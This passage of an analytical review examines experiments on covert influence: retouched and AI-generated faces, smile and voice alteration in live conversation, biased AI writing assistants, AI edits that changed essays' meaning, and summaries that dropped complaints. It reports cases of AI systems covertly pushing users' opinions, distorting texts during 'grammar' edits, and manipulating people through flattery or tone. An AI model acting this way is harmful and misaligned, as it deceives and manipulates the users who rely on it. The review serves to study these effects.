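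The experiment was too small to detect the effect of such subtle retouching. Its null result fits an effect of 0.06 about as well as an effect of zero. Alvero and colleagues also used a program, rather than people, to rate the attractiveness of the retouched photographs. The program's scores correlated with human ratings at just 0.48, slightly below the minimum of 0.50 that the researchers had set in advance, so the retouching may not have made the applicants look better to people at all. The researchers also didn't test whether anyone could spot the retouching.

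### An effect on the other applicants

The clearer result was for the twelve applicants with unaltered photographs. Participants who had seen the AI-generated faces rated these applicants 0.15 points lower for hireability and 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness than participants who had seen only real, unedited faces. They also chose to interview 72.5% of these applicants, compared with 77.4% in the other group. Seeing retouched photographs had no such effect.

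An ordinary face looks plainer after a very attractive one, which psychologists call a contrast effect. If contrast is the explanation, the altered images raised the standard of comparison and so made people who had not edited their images look worse.

The evidence is good but not conclusive. Alvero and colleagues published their plan in advance and used the same twelve applicants in every group, but the results for hireability and interviews were only just statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.04. The AI-generated faces also differed from the real ones in polish, familiarity and ethnic mix as well as attractiveness, so any of these could have caused the effect. Typical AI-generated faces may also have a smaller effect, because the researchers picked faces with an average attractiveness of 5.75, higher than the average for any generator they audited.

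This experiment does come with some evidence about noticing, though not from the same participants. In a separate study, 550 people judged whether faces were real or AI-generated, with a bonus for accuracy. They correctly called the eight AI-generated faces artificial in 79% of judgments, and wrongly called the eight real ones artificial in 22%. This gives:

d′ = z(0.79) − z(0.22) ≈ 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6

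Many participants in the hiring experiment could therefore probably have spotted the artificial faces if asked. It is not known whether they did so while reading about qualifications. The influence may have been hidden even from those who did, if they didn't realise that the faces were affecting how they rated the next applicant.

### Dating profiles and the cost of looking edited

A filter can also make people trust someone less. In *Swipe right?*, Appel, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) showed 241 single women in their twenties Tinder profiles of four men, two with unedited photographs and two with photographs improved using the editing app FaceApp. No woman saw both versions of the same man.

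The filter raised attractiveness from 3.36 to 5.14 out of 7 and the women's interest in dating the men from 2.90 to 4.30, but it lowered trustworthiness from 4.58 to 4.34. The effect on attractiveness was very large, at 1.50 on a scale similar to Cohen's d, compared with 1.03 for dating interest and 0.23 for the loss of trust.

Appel and colleagues then estimated how much each judgement contributed to the 1.41-point rise in dating interest. Greater attractiveness added 1.73 points, lower trust subtracted 0.08, and something they had not measured subtracted 0.25, which they suggest may be because some women saw the men as vain. This breakdown is less certain than the overall effect, because the researchers randomised only the filter. Women who already wanted to date a man may have rated him as more attractive for that reason.

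One likely reason trust fell here but rose in Gulati's experiment is that the women could see the editing. In a pilot study, 42 other women had rated how enhanced each photograph looked, and the researchers kept only the men whose filtered photographs looked moderately enhanced. A filter may therefore bring the benefits of the halo effect as long as viewers don't suspect it, but reduce trust somewhat once they do.

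That explanation is plausible but untested. The experiments also differed in setting, and people on dating apps have particular reasons to worry about deception. One of the three statements that measured trust was "The person looks genuine to me", which a woman might reject just because the photograph looked edited. Women who often edited their own photographs did not show a significantly larger drop in trust, although one might expect them to be better at spotting a filter. Appel's team did not ask the women in the main experiment whether they had noticed anything, because they worried that the question would suggest the idea.

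The filter led women to rate the men as more attractive but trust them less. Yet women who gave the men higher attractiveness ratings also tended to trust them more, with a correlation of 0.56, so predicting the filter's effect on trust from that correlation alone would have been misleading.

### Filters in a video appeal

*The Filtered Appeal* (Herring, Yang and Dainas, 2024) used videos instead of photographs. In each video, a male or female actor posed as an art student asking for donations to replace a broken laptop. Each actor's video had three versions, which the researchers intended to show the actor at low, medium and high attractiveness. Each of 860 people watched one version, rated the actor and the appeal, and said how much they would give.

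The results were mixed, mainly because the filters did not significantly change how attractive viewers found either actor, so the experiment could hardly test the effect of attractiveness. The low version of the woman was also a poor baseline. The researchers had made it with a filter designed to make her look untrustworthy, with lower eyebrows and smaller eyes, but viewers trusted it more than the medium version. Men were less willing than women to give to the most heavily beautified version of the woman, which was the clearest sign that a filter might backfire.

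Herring and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the filters mostly went undetected, because viewers did not rate the filtered videos as less natural. Naturalness ratings are a weak test of awareness, since a viewer who spots a filter may still find the speaker's manner natural, and a viewer who finds an unedited video stilted will give it a low score. The man's average rating was 4.13 without a filter, 4.35 with a mild one and 4.20 with a strong one. These differences were not significant, but with about 140 viewers per version, a fair number could still have noticed the filter. There was no unedited video of the woman to compare with, and viewers rated both beautified versions of her video as significantly less natural than the other version.

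### Candidates who look like the voter

The best evidence that an altered face can influence people without their noticing comes from an older voting study that used ordinary morphing software instead of AI. In *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) blended voters' own faces into photographs of political candidates. They ran three experiments over three years with more than 1,000 voters across the United States. According to Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them?*, one experiment used George Bush and John Kerry, another Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, and the last possible candidates for the 2008 presidential election.

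Voters judged candidates partly by how much the candidates resembled them, even in high-profile elections. According to a Stanford University news report, the resemblance was enough to win over people who did not know the candidates well or did not fully share their positions or party. Good Authority takes the findings as a sign that a candidate's appearance has little influence, since it mattered less to everyone else. That is fair, but close elections often depend on voters with weak loyalties.

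A blended photograph of a candidate does not rely on the halo effect. It is made to influence one voter and would be useless on anyone else, whereas a beauty filter pushes every viewer's judgement in roughly the same direction. An outsider who compared the photographs shown to two voters would see slight differences in the candidate's face.

According to the same news report, nobody swayed by a blended photograph could tell that it was a blend. A comparison of groups can't identify who was swayed, but the researchers reportedly blended the faces of about 600 people. If they asked all 600 and none recognised the blend, a standard rule of thumb puts the true rate of recognition below 3/600, or 0.5%, with 95% confidence, which is a much tighter limit than most awareness checks provide.

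People's reports may not capture everything they noticed. A voter might have felt that the candidate looked vaguely familiar, without knowing why, and liked the candidate because of it. That voter would have noticed the resemblance but not the alteration. Voters are probably more likely to notice changes to a famous candidate's face than to an unfamiliar one, and they already have firmer opinions about famous candidates.

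## What happens when faces or voices are altered in live conversation?

Altering a face or voice while people talk can change how they feel about each other and how they themselves feel. Most people in the experiments reported noticing nothing, though the experiments are small and their checks for awareness are mostly weak. Altering a face can also have effects in conversation that it can't have in a still photograph, because people react to each other. Someone on a video call who sees a smile that has been made warmer may become warmer in return, and the other person then responds to that.

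### Speed dates with adjusted smiles

Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, arranged video speed dates for 31 single heterosexual people in their twenties. Each person had four dates of four minutes and could talk about anything. During each date, software tracked both faces and reshaped features such as the mouth, so that each person seemed to smile slightly more or slightly less than they did. The adjustment stayed constant throughout. People saw their partner's altered face but never their own.

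On each date in the experiment, the software either raised or lowered the man's smile, and separately raised or lowered the woman's. Everyone had one date in each of the four combinations.

Before a date, participants looked at a photograph of their partner and answered four questions on 7-point scales: how much they would want to see this person again, how much they thought the person would want to see them, how good the conversation would be, and how much the person was smiling. After the date, they answered the same questions about the conversation. The researchers analysed the change in their answers.

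Because some people warm to everyone and others are liked by everyone, Arias-Sarah and colleagues also adjusted for who was rating whom. Suppose ratings rise by 0.5 points on average over a date. Ana's ratings of men rise by 0.3 more than that, and women's ratings of Ben rise by 0.2 more than their ratings of other men. Ana's rating of Ben should then rise by 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1 point. If it rises by 1.4, the remaining 0.4 is specific to their date, and the researchers tested whether that remainder depends on the smiles. They report that the effects also appear in the unadjusted ratings.

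### Attraction was highest when both smiles were raised

People most wanted to see their partner again when the software had increased both people's smiles. Attraction was higher on these dates than on dates where it had increased one smile and reduced the other (d above 0.55). People also rated conversations higher when both smiles had been altered in the same direction, even when both had been reduced.

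People were also more confident that their partner wanted to see them again when the software had increased the partner's smile. Their confidence was 0.33 points higher, with a standard error of 0.13. The effect is unsurprising, since a smile is a common sign of interest.

The article's title is slightly stronger than the design supports, because no dates had unaltered faces. Raising both people's smiles may have made them more attracted to each other than they would have been on an ordinary call. But mismatched smiles may instead have put people off, and attraction on the matched dates may have been normal.

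More surprisingly, people's ratings depended on how the software altered their own smile, even though they could not see the change. The change must have influenced them through their partner. For example, if software makes an applicant appear to smile more in a video interview, the recruiter may become friendlier, which may help the applicant relax and give better answers. The recruiter's higher rating would then be partly a response to a better interview. The alteration would influence the applicant without ever appearing on their screen, so they could not notice it however closely they paid attention.

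It is unclear how this happened on the dates. Arias-Sarah and colleagues expected people to copy the artificial smiles, but found no sign of this. Men's voices did change when the software raised a woman's smile, with two of the resonances that shape a voice's timbre rising by about 45 hertz. Unexpectedly, partners also timed their happy expressions most closely together when both smiles had been lowered. The researchers suggest that people work harder to build rapport with someone who looks less pleased. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the experiment measured enough things that one or two surprises are to be expected by chance.

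### What 31 people can show

Arias-Sarah and colleagues calculated that they needed 33 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, and they had 31. But they compared all four combinations with each other at a stricter level of 0.8%, at which a true effect of that size would reach significance only about half the time.

The stricter level also affects how far to trust the size of the effect. With 31 people, a difference passes it only if d is at least:

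2.83 / √31 ≈ 0.51

The test statistic had to exceed 2.83 for a result to be significant, so any significant comparison was bound to look medium-sized or larger, as in the small studies of old-age priming. Taken at face value, a d of 0.55 from 31 people is compatible with a true effect from about 0.2 to 0.9.

There were also only 60 dates, or about 15 for each combination. If a date goes well, both people tend to rate it highly, so two ratings of one date provide less information than ratings of two separate dates. A handful of couples who happened to get on could noticeably raise a combination's average.

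Despite these problems, it is reasonable to believe that the smiles affected the dates. The interaction between the two smiles had a p-value of about 0.001 for attraction and an even lower one for conversation quality, which is stronger evidence than most of the hidden-brand experiments have. But the size of the effect is too uncertain to quote with any confidence. The experiment also provides very little evidence about effects as small as those of light retouching, because detecting a d of 0.1 with this kind of design would take nearly 800 people.

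### Did the daters notice?

The article's summary describes participants as "totally unaware" of the alterations. The evidence for this comes from the conversations, which the researchers transcribed and searched for comments, and from a funnel debriefing with three questions. Participants first compared the sound and picture with those of services such as Skype, then said whether the video set-up had given people a fair impression of each other. Finally, the researchers told them that software had changed the smiles seen by some randomly chosen participants, and asked how likely it was that they were in this group, on a scale from certain that there was a manipulation to certain that there was none.

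The last question is good because it names the alteration and lets people express a faint suspicion. But its wording also included the claim that the alteration was "not easy to detect", which gives someone who half-noticed something odd a reason to answer "I don't know". A bigger problem is that the story about randomly chosen participants was untrue. The software had altered every face on every date, so there was no unaltered group to compare the answers with. Even if none of the 31 had noticed, the true rate of noticing could still be as high as 9%.

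The researchers could easily have added a forced-choice test, because they had recorded both the original and the altered video of every date. They could have played participants short clips of both and asked which one they had seen. *Unconscious and Distinctive Control of Vocal Pitch and Timbre* used a similar check. Participants in that experiment held vowel sounds while software altered what they heard, and were then played the original and modified recordings and asked whether they noticed a difference.

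The daters might well have passed such a test, because the experimenter had adjusted the strength of the alteration by eye to make it subtle but visible. As with retouched photographs, passing would not prove that they had noticed the alteration at the time. But if they had failed, that would have been much better evidence than the debriefing that they hadn't noticed it.

The ratings of smiling are only weak evidence that the altered smiles influenced daters without being noticed. When the software raised a partner's smile, the effect on how interested the partner seemed was about 2.4 standard errors from zero. The effect on ratings of smiling was about 1.4, which is not significant. Under the dissociation method, this pattern would suggest that the smile changed what the daters inferred without changing what they saw. But the gap between the two effects is small enough that it could easily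 be chance, so the daters may have seen the extra smiling about as well as they responded to it.

### Avatars that smile more

In an earlier experiment, people clearly saw more smiling. In *Let the Avatar Brighten Your Smile* (Oh, Bailenson and colleagues, 2016), pairs of same-sex strangers played a guessing game and then chatted through cartoon-like avatars. Cameras tracked each person's face, and the avatar copied it. For some pairs, the software made every smile 1.5 times as strong. The avatar of a person who never smiled would not have smiled either, whereas the software shifted the daters' faces the whole time. The researchers had first tried multiplying smiles by 1.2, but pilot participants thought the result looked much like a normal smile.

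On a 7-point scale, participants rated their agreement that their partner's avatar had smiled at 5.24 with normal smiles and 6.43 with enhanced ones. People in the enhanced-smile group also felt better afterwards (2.95 against 2.57 on a 5-point scale), had a stronger sense of being with their partner, and used more positive words to describe the experience. They did not like their partner significantly more, although the difference was in that direction (p = 0.06), and they were no slower to switch from the avatars to a face-to-face chat.

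The enhancement changed ratings of smiling by about 1.05 standard deviations and mood by about 0.5. People's reports of the smiles were therefore the more sensitive measure, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the smiles had worked without being perceived. If anything went unnoticed, it was the alteration, because people saw a cheerful partner and had no reason to attribute the smiles to software.

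Oh and colleagues say that more than 90% of participants could not detect the enhancement. They checked this with an open question about the purpose of the study, so the result shows only that few people volunteered a suspicion. Two readers identified four people, all in the enhanced group, whose answers either suspected an alteration or mentioned that the avatar looked happy. The researchers dropped these four, which could make the groups differ for reasons unrelated to the smiles. The risk is minor here, because even if all four had moods two standard deviations below the rest of their group, including them would have lowered the group's average by only about 0.1 points, compared with a difference of 0.38 between the groups.

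Both avatars in a pair always had the same kind of smile, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing a happier face from the effect of being treated as a happier person. The main advantage of the speed-dating design is that it can, in principle, separate these two effects.

### Hearing oneself sound happier

Software can also alter a person's voice before it reaches their own ears. In *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states*, Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested whether people who hear themselves sounding happy come to feel happier. According to Waseda University's *How do our own voices affect our emotional states?*, 112 Japanese participants read a short story aloud while listening to their own voice. After two minutes, the software began to change the voice's tone very gradually towards happiness, sadness or fear.

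People who heard themselves sounding happy reported feeling more positive than before, and those who heard themselves sounding sad reported feeling less positive. Their skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, also changed, so the evidence doesn't rest entirely on self-reports. Speakers often adjust their pitch when they hear an error in their own voice, but these participants did not adjust theirs to cancel the alteration. They were reading alone, so the experiment does not show how a listener would respond.

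Most participants did not notice the manipulation, but some did. *DAVID*, a later paper about voice-altering software, reports that participants in this study did not detect it. But *Vocal signals only impact speakers' own emotions when they are self-attributed* (Goupil, Johansson and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up involving several of the original researchers, puts the detection rate at 14%, or roughly 16 of the 112 participants.

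Goupil and colleagues wanted more people to notice, so they could compare those who did with those who didn't. They had 48 people read out 36 everyday scenarios, such as receiving good or bad news, and talk about how they would feel. Each alteration faded in over 2.5 seconds, and the voice switched between happy, sad and unaltered after every four scenarios. The happy voice was half a semitone higher and brighter in tone, and the sad one was a little lower and darker.

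A funnel debriefing showed that 17 people (35%) had noticed the change to their voice. Of the other 31, 23 said their voice had sounded absolutely fine, and 8 had found it strange but blamed the headphones. The happy voice made these 31 rate their imagined feelings as more positive, by about 0.16 standard deviations of their usual ratings. The sad voice had no such effect. Among the 17 who noticed, neither voice made a significant difference.

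This is the most useful result in the section for an evaluator. The people who noticed seem not to have shown the effect, whereas a sceptic about unnoticed influence would expect them to be responsible for it. The comparison is also fairer than in the retouching experiment, because everyone heard all three voices. A crude debriefing is not an obvious explanation either, because mistakes in sorting people into the two groups would tend to hide a difference between them.

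However, the evidence that the groups differ is modest (p = 0.026), and noticing was not randomly assigned. People who notice a half-semitone change may hear pitch differences better, or may be less affected by their own voice for some other reason. Telling a random half of the speakers about the alteration would better test whether awareness protects them.

It is also debatable whether all 31 were unaware. Fifteen of them shifted their pitch when the software altered it, mostly in the direction that would cancel the change, so their brains apparently registered an error. The test for this would flag about 6 of the 31 by chance, well short of the 15 observed. The happy voice affected ratings only when people did not compensate, though this result is barely significant (p = 0.047). Goupil's team calls the compensation implicit detection, which would mean that the voice influences people only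 when neither they nor their vocal control system detects the change.

### A visible score with a hidden bias

Software can influence how a person comes across without altering their face or voice. In *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* (2022), Futami, Yanase and colleagues displayed an emotion score from 0 to 100 beside a person on screen. The student participants knew that AI had produced the scores, but not that the researchers had skewed them. They watched recorded 30-second clips, although similar scores could appear during a video call.

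One clip showed a politician attacking an opponent in the Japanese parliament. All 44 students watched it once without scores and rated the politician's emotions at 3.2 out of 10 on average. They then watched it again, half with scores averaging 5 out of 100 and half with scores averaging 50. The group shown the higher scores came away with a more favourable impression of the politician's emotions, words and actions. In a second experiment, lower scores made a cheerful runner seem less positive to another 36 students. In a third, 17 students rated a neutral-looking job interviewer more favourably after watching the interviewer with very positive scores than they had before, but there was no comparison group.

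The statistical significance of the results seems overstated. Each student gave six ratings, and the analysis appears to treat them as if they came from different people. The effect on impressions of the runner was large enough that it may well remain significant after correcting for this, but the effect for the politician was only just significant without the correction.

Futami and colleagues call the effect unconscious, but they did not check what the students were aware of. A student who sees a score of 5 may deliberately lower their own rating, reasonably assuming that the software measures something. A faulty thermometer can mislead people in the same way, without any unconscious process. The students did not know that the scores were wrong. An evaluator could test how much that mattered by telling some of them about the bias before the second viewing. If those students' impressions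 still moved as far as everyone else's, the influence would be much harder to explain as misplaced trust.

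## Do AI suggestions and edits shift opinions unnoticed?

Writing with a biased AI assistant can shift people's opinions, and most users say afterwards that its suggestions were balanced. There is weaker evidence that AI edits to a finished text influence its readers. AI editors often change what a text means, but when researchers kept the argument and softened only the wording, readers' judgements barely changed.

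### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, a language model (software that generates text by predicting likely next words). Whenever they paused, the assistant suggested how to continue, and they could accept the suggestion word by word. They didn't know that the software was also sending the model an instruction, which for half of them was to explain why social media is good and for the other half why it is bad.

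In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinions about as far the other way (d = 0.19). The study had no group with a neutral assistant, so simply having an assistant might explain a shift in one direction, but not shifts in both. People did most of the writing themselves, accepting no suggested words in 63% of their sentences and taking only 11.5% of sentences entirely from the model.

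*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended this to five more topics in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, according to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). Some had an assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of it. Participants then gave their opinion on a scale from 1 (no) through 3 (not sure) to 5 (yes), according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. Assuming a typical standard deviation of about 1.3, that is a d of roughly 0.35, which is larger than the 2023 effect and several times the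 effect of retouching in the hiring example.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked people for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's opinion shifted. Opinions shifted towards the assistant's side among people who had the assistant, but not in the control group.

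### Reading an argument or helping to write it

To test whether the suggestions worked simply because they contained good arguments, Williams-Ceci's team gave a third group in the first experiment a fixed list of the AI's arguments to read before writing unaided. The list shifted opinions less than the assistant did. The team concludes that the assistant works partly by getting people to put its views into their own writing. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concluded more cautiously that the added information does not fully explain the effect.

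The more cautious claim is safer because the assistant's users may have paid more attention to the arguments than people who read the same ones in a list. People can skim a list once and forget it, whereas suggestions keep appearing while the writer is deciding what to say next.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, but mentioned three candidates. The first is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having written something one doesn't believe, which people can relieve by changing their stated opinion to match. The second is self-perception, in which people who have just praised standardised tests may infer that they like them. The third is biased scanning, in which writing about one side makes its arguments come to mind more easily.

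Whether the influence is unnoticed depends on the explanation. Williams-Ceci describes the dissonance account as a conscious adjustment, so people would know they had changed their answer, even if they didn't attribute the change to the assistant. The other two accounts don't require awareness. The shift might also fade if people only wanted to be consistent with an essay they had just finished. The experiments measured opinions soon after the writing, so they can't show whether the shift lasts.

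About 30% of the assistant's users in the first experiment accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. This does not rule out the theory that people adopt views they have helped to write, because someone can reject the wording of a suggestion and still make the same point. This group was also self-selected. In the 2023 experiment, users who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so opponents of testing were probably overrepresented in the 30%, which would make a shift towards testing harder to see. But confident writers may also be less likely to accept suggestions, and they may like standardised tests because they did well on them, which would make the shift look larger.

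### Unaware of the bias or of its effect?

Jakesch and colleagues measured awareness by asking users how far they agreed with two statements. The statement about the bias was "The writing assistant's suggestions were reasonable and balanced," and the one about its effect was "The writing assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument."

The answers show that noticing bias in the suggestions is different from noticing their influence. When the assistant took the user's side, only 10% of users said its suggestions were not balanced, but 34% said it had affected their thinking. When it took the opposite side, 30% noticed the imbalance and only about 20% reported an effect. In the 2026 experiments, roughly three-quarters of users called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and Dolan reports that most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

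The statement about balance is a crude awareness check. A user who sees that every suggestion favours testing, but finds them all sensible, may well agree that they were "reasonable and balanced". There is also no false-alarm rate, because nobody used a neutral assistant. Suppose 10% of people would call even a neutral assistant unbalanced. The 30% who noticed in 2023 would then give:

d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.10) ≈ −0.52 + 1.28 ≈ 0.76

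If 30% would say the same of a neutral assistant, d′ would be zero. An evaluator could test this by adding a group whose assistant argues both sides.

Denials are even harder to interpret because, as with the recruiters, a shift in the average can't show that any particular person is wrong to deny an effect. The 2023 rise in approval from 35% to 45% could have come from just 10 in every 100 people changing their minds. More than 10% of users reported an effect on their thinking, so the people who knew about the influence might account for the whole rise.

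The same argument works less well for the bias in 2026. If everyone who called the suggestions balanced had kept their original opinion, the remaining quarter would have had to move by an average of about:

0.45 / 0.25 = 1.8 points

That is almost half the length of the scale, a lot for one short essay, so some people who saw no bias almost certainly changed their opinions too. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that people were influenced by a bias they did not report, and weaker evidence that they failed to notice their own opinions changing.

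The 2023 experiment suggests one way people could fail to notice that their opinions had shifted. At the end, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought of social media before taking part. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions nearly the same, but the assistant affected these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some users may have misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one, and people who think they always held a view would not notice a change. The difference is small enough that chance could explain part of it.

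### Why warnings did not help

In the second 2026 experiment, Williams-Ceci's team warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". If the influence depended on people not knowing about the bias, telling them should have weakened it.

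The result resembles the case of the recruiter who reads the stamp "retouched" and still gives the higher rating. It differs from the hidden drink brands experiment, where a warning removed the effect, and the altered voices experiment, where people who noticed the change seemed unaffected by it. One possible reason is that people who are warned about bias still don't know what they would have thought otherwise. Someone who has just written a sensible paragraph about the death penalty with an assistant can't easily separate the assistant's contribution from their own.

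The experiment can't show that warnings are useless, though. If it had four groups of about 275 people and a shift of d = 0.35, a simple comparison would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect of a warning that halved the shift. Accounting for people's earlier opinions improves those odds, but the experiment could still have missed a modest benefit. Williams-Ceci suspects that warnings might work better if they appeared alongside each suggestion.

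### What an AI editor changes

Autocomplete can influence the writer, but software edits to a finished text are more likely to influence the reader, who, like the recruiter, sees only the altered version.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared AI edits of student essays with the students' own revisions. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students had written essays about self-driving cars and revised them after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the original drafts and the comments to three language models, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the essay. They then used software that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured how far each revision, whether by a student or a model, had moved from its draft.

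The students' revisions moved a short way in various directions, while the AI revisions moved much further and mostly in the same direction. The AI revisions also made the writing more emotional. When the models made general revisions, they increased positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%, while the students changed their use of emotional words by less than about 5%. The software counts words without regard to context, so these figures measure tone only roughly.

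Even a request to correct grammar could change an argument. One student wrote that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. When asked to correct the grammar, one of the models reversed the first claim, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, but removed the "perhaps" and added a hope of enjoying the technology's advantages later. A reader would probably attribute the resulting inconsistency to the student.

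This is only an example, however, and Abdulhai and colleagues rely mainly on examples to support their claim that editing changed essays' conclusions. Some of their instructions also asked for more than their names suggest. The "minimal" one told the model to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length. Without the expert's comments, two of the models moved essays roughly five to nine times as far under this instruction as when asked to fix the grammar. Many of the comments asked for better arguments, and on another measure, adding them to the grammar request roughly tripled how far essays moved. A plain request to correct grammar therefore changes essays far less than the headline results imply.

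The best-known figure in the study comes from a separate experiment that did not involve editing. Abdulhai's team asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an AI chatbot however they liked. Among those who had it write much of their essay, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot but not how heavily people used it, so the difference may partly reflect that people with no strong opinion were more willing to let it write. The heavy users did notice a change in their writing, rating their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as everyone else.

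The study also covered peer reviews for a 2026 AI conference. For papers with one human review and one that detection software classed as AI-generated, the AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43 out of 10, and the human ones 4.13. These reviews could affect which papers a conference accepts, but researchers who hand their reviewing to AI may also be more lenient or less careful than those who don't. None of these comparisons measures whether an altered text changes readers' opinions.

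### Do readers respond to softer wording?

To isolate the effect of tone, an experiment has to change the wording but keep the facts the same. Feroz and Kunst (2026) came close to this in *Can AI Debias the News?* They showed 176 American conservatives ten opinion headlines from the liberal broadcaster MSNBC, each with a short description under it. For each headline, each person saw at random either the original or a version in which AI had replaced emotional words with milder ones. For example, an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became "criticism" of it.

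The milder words made no detectable difference. Trust in the headlines rose by 0.05 points on a 7-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.17), and readers were no more willing to consider the writer's view. This null result is more informative than the one for light retouching because each person rated ten headlines, which made the estimate precise. Ratings in a pilot study had a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the top of the interval corresponds to a standardized effect (Cohen's d) of only about 0.17 / 1.7 = 0.1.

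Another 100 conservatives saw both versions side by side and rated the milder ones as less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 compared with 63.1. This is the reverse of unnoticed influence, because people could detect the change when comparing versions, but it hardly affected their judgement when they saw only one. Evaluators should therefore not estimate an edit's influence by asking people to compare versions.

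Simulated readers would also have been misleading. Feroz and Kunst had six language models play the part of the 176 participants, with matching ages, backgrounds and attitudes. All six responded to the milder words on every measure. One model's trust ratings rose by 0.27 points, about five times the estimated change for real people.

In a second experiment, AI reframed the headlines more thoroughly. This time conservatives found them more trustworthy and complete and were more willing to engage with them, and liberals did not turn against the new versions. But the reframing changed more than the tone. One original headline called Trump's action a "license to discriminate", while the new version said it was "viewed as" permitting discrimination. The second claim is weaker, so it is reasonable to trust it more. Even the simple word swaps were not perfectly neutral, since conservatives who compared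 the versions thought a factual claim had changed in 24% of cases.

Larger changes can have larger effects. Researchers at the University of California San Diego gave 70 people either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. People said they would buy the product 84% of the time after reading a summary and 52% of the time after reading the original, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*. (UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* calls this "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 60% more likely.) The summaries also left out complaints, such as a headlamp's stiff headband, so people who read them got different facts as well as a different tone.

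MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* explains that the researchers had also looked for extreme cases, such as summaries that made negative reviews positive. Their own figures suggest that such cases are rare. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models on 1,000 Amazon reviews and found that only 1–2% of summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers. The 32-point gap therefore shows how large an effect a badly distorted summary can have, but it is a poor estimate of the average effect.

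People may also just like edited text. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers compared research abstracts written by a person, edited by AI or generated by AI, and 45% preferred the edited ones. This preference was strongest among readers who knew which was which (55%), so it did not depend on hiding the editing. However, readers can prefer an abstract without believing its conclusions.

### The argument about tone settings

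A company can change its chatbot's tone for every user at once, and users have no other version to compare it with. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, argue that settings such as tone could change what people believe. Their article is theoretical and reports no experiment of its own.

The theory treats a chatbot's answers as testimony, like the word of an acquaintance. How far testimony moves someone depends on how reliable it seems, compared with how sure they already are. In a simple version of this idea, the new belief is a weighted average:

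new belief = (w₁ × old belief + w₂ × chatbot's claim) / (w₁ + w₂)

Here w₁ is the weight the person gives their old belief and w₂ is the weight they give the chatbot. Suppose someone rates a diet's benefits at 4 out of 10 and the chatbot's answer implies an 8. If w₁ is 9 and w₂ is 1, their rating moves to 4.4. If a warmer tone doubles w₂ to 2, an answer with the same facts moves their rating to about 4.7, and they may notice only that the chatbot is pleasant.

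Morrin and colleagues suggest that memory of earlier chats, a steady personality and a habit of agreeing with the user could all raise this weight. They place the effects on a spectrum from a gradual drift in opinion to the delusions some people have developed during long exchanges with chatbots. The delusions are weak evidence for the theory because, as Morrin and colleagues acknowledge, people who are already becoming unwell may use chatbots more. They also cite a more relevant experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, in which lengthening an answer made people more confident in it even when the extra text did not make it more accurate.

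The theory is plausible, but no result in this section shows that a tone setting changes beliefs while the facts stay the same. The milder headlines are the closest test, and they had no effect, but ten headlines from a distrusted broadcaster are very different from months of friendly conversation. The autocomplete results also don't fit the theory well. A warning that an assistant is biased should reduce the weight people give it, yet the warned users' opinions shifted about as much as the others'. Perhaps they didn't take the warning seriously, or perhaps the assistant influenced them through what they wrote themselves, in which case their trust in it would matter less than Morrin's team supposes.

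## What do tests of chatbot manipulation measure?

Most tests of chatbot manipulation measure whether people change their choices or beliefs after talking to a chatbot. Some also count the tactics the chatbot uses, such as flattery or false urgency. Few check carefully whether people noticed the influence, and the answers they collect are easy to misread. An experiment on choosing e-books comes closest to measuring both the influence and whether people noticed it.

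### A shop with sponsored books

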